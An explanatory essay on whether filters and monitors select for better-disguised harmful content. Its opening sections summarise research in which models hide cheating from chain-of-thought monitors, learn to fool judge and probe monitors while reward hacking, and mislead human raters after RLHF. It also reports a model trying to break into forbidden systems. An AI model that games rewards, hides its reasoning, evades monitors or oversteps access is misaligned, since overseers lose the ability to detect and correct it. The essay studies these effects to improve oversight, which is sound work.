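In one of three tasks, a small model could reliably get the answer only by reading it from the program that checked its work. The researchers penalised any mention of this in the output. The model kept submitting correct answers, so it was still reading them from the program, but its reasoning mentioned this less often. The researchers reduced this effect by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, and by changing the training so that it no longer rewarded reasoning merely for leading to safe-looking answers. These changes worked well in two of the tasks but lowered performance in the third.

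Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized an earlier version of the work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025). Shah pointed out that it used a single task in which cheating required little or no reasoning. The researchers had also set up the task so that the model couldn't earn rewards without cheating. Hiding the reasoning also seemed to reduce the number of tasks the model completed. The researchers replied that with four times as much training, the model revealed even less and completed more tasks.

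The later paper added two more tasks, which partly answers Shah, though the researchers accept that in one of them the model had changed its method and wasn't hiding anything. They also say their results don't conflict with earlier evidence that models keep their reasoning readable when they need it to solve the task. A simple cheat needs little thought, so a model can easily leave it out of its reasoning, but that may not be true of a complicated fraud.

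Evidence from full-sized models is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra includes incriminating information in its chain of thought less often than its predecessor. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. It could have received fewer flags because it behaved better or because it revealed less. In a separate test that recorded what the models did, the earlier model tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did, according to OpenAI. That suggests Astra's behaviour really improved, unless it recognised the test. OpenAI does not attribute the change in Astra's reasoning to training against a monitor, so this isn't a larger version of the 2025 experiment.

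### When training against a monitor teaches evasion

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the closest experiment to an output filter. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors judged its answers directly. In the main task, the model wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the tests meant to check them. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

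One type of monitor was a judge, a larger language model that scored each answer for cheating. The other was a probe, a small classifier that checked the model's internal activity for signs of cheating as the model wrote. Both monitors had been highly accurate before training started, but with an ordinary penalty from either one, most runs still ended in widespread cheating.

The rewards show why a monitor's accuracy at the start isn't enough. A program earned 0.5 points if it ran and 3 more if it passed the tests, but lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Cheating always passed the tests, so it earned 3.5 - 3d on average, where d is the share of cheating that the monitor flags. About 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so honesty earned 1.55 - 3f, where f is the share of honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. Cheating therefore earns more than honesty whenever d - f is below 0.65. If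 the monitor flags 90% of cheating and 5% of honest work, honesty earns more. But if the model then finds ways of cheating that lower d below 70%, cheating earns more again.

To test this, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real judge and probe, even though those had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor repeats the same mistakes, so the model learns to exploit them during training, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

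The disguise also worked on monitors that weren't used in training. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three others. The model had evidently learned to make its cheating look innocent to language models in general. The experiment didn't test whether the cheating would also have looked innocent to a human programmer.

With the probe, the model at first cheated in ways the probe already tended to miss. Later the model's internal activity also changed, so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training. This second change hides the cheating from the probe without altering the text, so it can't make the text more persuasive.

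Evasion was not inevitable, and the way the researchers used the monitor made a large difference.

| Use of the monitor | Cheating | Learned evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Small or infrequent penalties | Continued | Little, since cheating paid despite the penalties |
| Large or frequent penalties | Fell | More |
| Leaving out answers that the probe flagged, with no penalty | Continued where the probe missed it | No change in internal activity |
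| Probe trained on earlier runs, then used to repeat those runs | Did not take hold | None |
| The same probe used on new runs | Fell | About as much as with an ordinary probe |

The only method that prevented both cheating and evasion required doing each run twice, which would be too expensive for most large models. In 40% of the runs with the harshest penalty, the model ended up writing only wrong answers that scored well with the probe. Its text was better disguised but useless, like spam too distorted to read.

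More capable judges also helped. They lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had done about equally well beforehand. Easier tasks reduced cheating too. Without any monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones, since a model that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain from cheating.

These small effects of pressure seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that light pressure helped, but the two experiments penalised different things, and OpenAI used a much stronger model, which may have been able to solve more of its tasks honestly. Wong and colleagues caution that they used one small model and loopholes they understood in advance. Larger models might disguise their cheating better, and a developer who doesn't know what form the cheating will take would have trouble building a good monitor.

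### Training on human approval

An older experiment did test people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the chatbot to write answers with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating works like a filter's score, except that it rewards text people approve of instead of penalising text that looks harmful.

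The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests. The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

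After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
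| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these setups, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because people used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Polish explains only part of the effect. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. But their faulty programs were harder to read than before, and people still accepted more of them. Training seems to have favoured whatever got past the evaluators, whether or not it was clearer.

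Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. These models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the problem, so the gap between what people approve and what is correct probably caused it.

This is the closest to a direct test of whether selection produces more persuasive errors, and it found that selection does. The result doesn't fully apply to output filters, because rewarding approval selects for persuasion directly, while a harm filter selects for looking harmless. The two overlap for scams but hardly at all for open threats. The models were also small even for their time, and people given more than a few minutes might have caught more of the mistakes.

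Later work suggests that a good enough monitor can counter this kind of selection. Wong and colleagues tested their methods on two tasks in which training encouraged misleading answers. One rewarded medical answers partly for agreeing with the patient, and the model learned to endorse patients' mistaken diagnoses. The other rewarded biographies for containing many facts, and the model learned to make facts up. No human readers took part, so the experiments measured the model's false statements but not whether people would believe them.

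A simple penalty from a judge reduced the flattery somewhat but did not reduce the invented facts. The researchers then used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier tasks. Agreement with mistaken patients fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and the answers were otherwise as good as before. In the biographies, the rate of invention fell by 86 points, to almost zero. Most of that improvement depended on the more capable judge and the lower threshold. Even after similar improvements, the probe reduced invention in the biographies by only 9 points, because it recognised only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during training.

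## Which filter designs give disguise the least advantage?

Rewording a harmful text helps the author only if it changes the filter's decision without spoiling the text's effect on readers. Companies that run filters can make this harder by using a classifier that identifies meaning more accurately. They can also judge things that the author can't reword, and change how much an author gains from a slightly lower score.

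### Signals outside the text

In the earlier invoice example, 980 suppliers and 20 thieves sent the same note, so no classifier could separate them by its wording. Suppose that 18 of the thieves and 20 of the suppliers write from accounts less than a week old. A filter that holds invoices from new accounts until someone checks them stops 18 of the 20 frauds and delays 2% of the honest invoices. Rewriting the note doesn't help the thieves get past this filter. They would have to wait for their accounts to age, or buy or steal older ones.

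A filter that is stricter with unknown senders also penalizes honest newcomers. Graham pointed out that such a filter can't be especially strict, because old friends often write from new addresses.

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Facebook uses to find accounts involved in spam, scams and other abuse. The system calculates more than 20,000 features for each account, largely by combining information about the friends, groups and devices connected to it. A scammer can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. Scammers who try to look normal by befriending many real people get many requests rejected, which is itself suspicious.

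The test used accounts that had already got past Facebook's earlier checks. When set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, the system caught half of the abusive accounts. A model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach that 95% at any setting. During a month of live use, abusive accounts averaged 3.8% of the total, compared with an estimated 5.2% without the system.

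Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detection systems within hours, but Xu and colleagues saw no sign of them adapting during that month. The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, though removing so many abusive accounts saved more than that. The system does not cover genuine users, so it offers little protection against people who post abuse from their own accounts.

Scammers and spammers also need a way to collect money. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the banks that processed card payments for online shops that relied heavily on spam to sell counterfeit drugs and pirated software. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. A seller that lost its bank could spend weeks finding another and lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank kept.

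The researchers placed orders with these shops for two years and recorded which merchant accounts took the payments. When an account fell out of use without a complaint, the seller's next payment went through the same bank 36% of the time. When a brand owner had complained to the card network, this happened about 10% of the time. Complaints rarely stopped sales altogether, since 21% of the next orders failed after a complaint and 18% failed without one. Complaints seemed to work better against pirated software, where the figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% comes from only 16 accounts.

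The sellers then started disguising their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the correct category code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% had a false one, such as the code for grocery stores. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, and one of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions so that brand owners would have no grounds for complaint, although customers might not recognise the generic names. Sellers could still hide, but some of their methods lost them customers.

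A platform can check who is paying for an advertisement. Requiring advertisers to prove their identity cut scam ads immediately, by up to 29%, in the countries that had the requirement, according to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). But Meta's system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in one of the documents that the harm would move with them. Checking every advertiser everywhere would close this gap, at a cost of about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

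Meta (2026) plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads had broken the EU's Digital Services Act, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission called for better verification of advertisers, Abdullahi (2026) reports in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

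### What to tell a blocked author

The searches that Lowd and Meek studied needed thousands of answers from the filter. A platform can slow such searches by limiting how much a new account may post, delaying its decisions and never revealing a score. Biggio and Roli also list adding some randomness to the filter's answers, but consider it an open question how much this helps. Randomness also means that the filter sometimes treats two identical texts differently, which is hard to justify to the person it blocks.

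A more basic weakness of secrecy is that an author can train a substitute filter on similar data and rewrite a text until it passes the substitute. According to Biggio and Roli, text that passes the substitute will often pass the real filter too, and the platform never sees the failed attempts.

Facebook faced this problem in 2018, when it published details of Rosetta, a system that reads the words in about a billion public images and videos a day. WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* reports that the anonymous leader of the QAnon conspiracy theory then linked to news stories about Rosetta, and that followers began making memes with distorted lettering they hoped the system couldn't read.

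This episode gives only limited support for secrecy. It shows that describing a filter can prompt people to try to evade it, but not that it helps them succeed. Nobody seemed to be trying to evade Rosetta before the announcement, but it was unclear whether the altered memes would get past it, and distorted lettering is harder for people to read too. Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote a book on content moderation, told WIRED that attacks show designers where a system is weak. If nobody challenges the system, its weaknesses may not come to light until it matters most.

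Telling users why the platform removed a particular post is a separate matter. About 9 in 100 of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes (a precision of about 91%), and users can hardly challenge a mistake if they don't know the reason for it. Explanations may also improve behaviour. In the Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deleting a comment with a warning reduced later violations, while silently hiding it had almost no effect.

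Telling users which rule a post broke, but not which words triggered the filter or what score the post received, seems a reasonable compromise. It shows ordinary users what they did wrong and adds little to what someone running thousands of tests could learn from seeing which posts disappear. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a better defence against such testing than keeping explanations vague.

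### Varied filters and frequent retraining

Graham wanted each user to have a personal filter, so that spammers couldn't tune one message to pass everywhere. Suppose ten email providers each have a tenth of all users, and a scammer rewrites a message until it passes one provider's filter. If all ten use the same filter, the message reaches everyone. If the other nine use different filters that each have a 30% chance of passing it, the message reaches 37% of users on average.

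The benefit depends on the filters making different mistakes. If a message that gets past one filter has a 90% chance of getting past each of the others, it still reaches 91% of users. The AI monitors that Wong and colleagues tested shared mistakes in this way, so ten filters trained on the same examples may miss mostly the same messages.

Running several classifiers on the same message can also add variety, but Biggio and Roli warn that combining them badly can make a system less secure. A drawback of personal filters is that each has only one user's mail to learn from. Graham suggested starting everyone with a shared filter and letting it adapt to each user, so filters would differ least among new users.

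Retraining a filter on recent examples shortens the time that any disguise works. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told WIRED that retraining can take from a few minutes to a few weeks and tends to lead to an arms race. If attackers adapt within hours, as Facebook has seen, a filter that takes weeks to retrain will usually be behind them. Operators can find new disguises sooner by setting up honeypots, which are email accounts or services that they deliberately leave open to attack to collect fresh spam.

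Designers can also train the filter on disguises that nobody has used yet, as Dalvi and colleagues did in their simulation. Real attackers may behave differently from simulated ones, so Biggio and Roli recommend checking the simulation against real attacks. They also note that some defences of this kind fit the filter so closely to known honest text that it rejects unusual honest text as well.

### Thresholds, reduced reach and human review

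A high blocking threshold makes a filter easier to evade. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), Meta's systems blocked an ad only when they calculated at least a 95% chance that it was fraudulent. A scammer whose ad scored 96% would have needed only a small change to get it through.

Lowering the threshold lets less disguised text through, but disguised text may make up a larger share of what still gets through. In the worked example, the filter blocked 90% of 900 crude messages and 30% of 100 disguised ones. If a stricter setting blocked 98% and 40%, only 18 crude messages and 60 disguised ones would get through. The disguised share would rise from 44% to 77%, while the number of people swayed would fall from 3 to about 2.

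Disguised messages score close to honest ones, so a filter can rarely catch more of them without also blocking more honest mail. If people also send 100,000 honest messages, and a stricter setting raises the share wrongly blocked from 0.1% to 1%, it blocks 900 more honest messages to protect one more reader. Graham had the same trouble with his early hand-written rules, which blocked more and more honest mail as he tried to catch the last few percent of spam.

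Showing borderline posts to fewer people, as Facebook does when it hides comments, reduces what an author gains from a slightly lower score. Suppose a platform removes posts that its classifier scores above 0.9 for harm, and an author rewords a post so that its score falls from 0.92 to 0.85. If every post below the threshold gets its normal audience of 10,000 views, the rewording gains the author 10,000 views. If the audience instead shrinks steadily from 100% at a score of 0.5 to zero at 0.9, the same rewording gains only 1,250. To regain most of the audience, the author would have to write a post that scores much lower.

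Facebook also reduces the reach of posts that might be hate speech but don't meet its bar for removal, which it keeps high partly to protect people who describe or condemn hate speech. In October 2021, it reported that hate speech's share of views had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 5 in every 10,000. Facebook credits the drop to all its tools together, so it's unclear how much reduced reach contributed. Reducing reach also means that fewer people see harmless posts with middling scores, and their authors may never find out.

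Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier lacks, but they are expensive. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a human judgement costs around a hundred times as much as a language model's. The researchers tested a language model on a live review queue at Google, where they work. It recognised 95.1% of the rule-breaking items, which let Google automate decisions on 41.5% of the queue and leave the rest to people. In another experiment, the model highlighted suspicious passages for reviewers, whose precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers caution that such help could also bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model.

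The 4.9% of rule-breaking items that the model missed probably include many of the best-disguised ones. If people review only the items that the model marks as suspicious or uncertain, nobody reads the ones it classifies as clearly harmless. Having people also read a small random sample of what the model clears would catch some of the missed items and show how common they are.

### How an operator could detect selection

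To find out whether a filter change selects for disguise, reviewers could randomly sample views of text that passed the filter before and after the change. They would mark the harmful texts and rate how well disguised each is, without knowing its filter score or which sample it came from. Researchers could then estimate the texts' effect by showing volunteers some of them, or safe imitations, and measuring what the volunteers believe or do.

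The results below are invented. Each is for a sample of 10,000 views, on the assumption that a crude text sways 1 reader in 100 and a disguised one sways 3 in 100.

| | Views of harmful text | Views of disguised harmful text | People swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 20 | 1.4 |
| After, sorting only | 40 | 16 | 0.7 |
| After, some rewriting | 40 | 30 | 1.0 |
| After, a lot of rewriting | 60 | 50 | 1.6 |

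With sorting alone, the disguised share of harmful views doubles from 20% to 40%, but the number of disguised views falls. Sorting only removes texts, so a rise in the number of disguised texts points to rewriting or new authors. In the third row, people have rewritten some texts, but the filter still reduces the harm. The harm claim holds only in the last row.

Readers who no longer see the blocked posts may spend more time on the others, as probably happened when Facebook removed anti-vaccine pages, so the operator should count separate posts as well as views. News events can also change what people write, so it helps to compare the results with a country or type of content where the filter stayed the same.

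The samples in the table are also too small. A rise from 20 disguised views to 30 could easily be chance. With 40,000 views in each sample, the same rates would give 80 and 120, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Counts of blocked texts can't replace these samples. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 texts one week and 600 the next. The drop could mean that 400 authors gave up, or that 400 disguised their texts and got them through. Similarly, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the number of scam ads the company removed in 2025, over 159 million, but not the number that people still saw.

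Trying the new filter on a small random group of users, the usual way to test a website change, can also mislead. Xu and colleagues explain that attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that affects only a few of their targets. The filter may do well in the trial but worse once everyone has it. A fair test must cover enough users to make evasion worth the effort and last long enough for attackers to respond.

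### The closest existing measurements

Facebook's work on abusive accounts comes close to this design, though it samples accounts rather than texts. Every day, people labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts, including ones that no system had flagged. If attackers had learned to evade the new system, either the share of abusive accounts would have risen or the system would have caught fewer of them. Xu and colleagues saw neither over a month, but that may be too short to rule out slower adaptation. They also developed the system they were judging.

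A change in how reviewers label content can look like a change in the content itself. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and other changes to reviewers' work, which affected how they labelled the samples. A test for selection could avoid this problem by having the same reviewers rate the old and new samples together. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, but the AI could miss disguised content, as Pinterest's method could.

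In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Facebook employee Plumb (2019) reports that a group of outside experts reviewed the company's measurements in 2019 and found them sound. The group asked for more detail, such as the prevalence of particular violations in particular parts of the world. ADL is much more critical, arguing that transparency reports reveal little about how common hateful content is or what effect it has. Facebook's published prevalence figures also don't measure how well disguised the content is.

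After Meta loosened its moderation in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before the change and the six months after (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and targeted hate from 6,900 to over 30,000 (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75% over roughly the same period (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025).

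The rise in open threats suggests that the stricter rules had been holding them back, though political events may explain part of the rise. Those figures are for comments, not views, and don't show whether coded abuse became rarer. Someone with access to the comments could check this by having people rate how disguised the abuse is in a random sample from each period.
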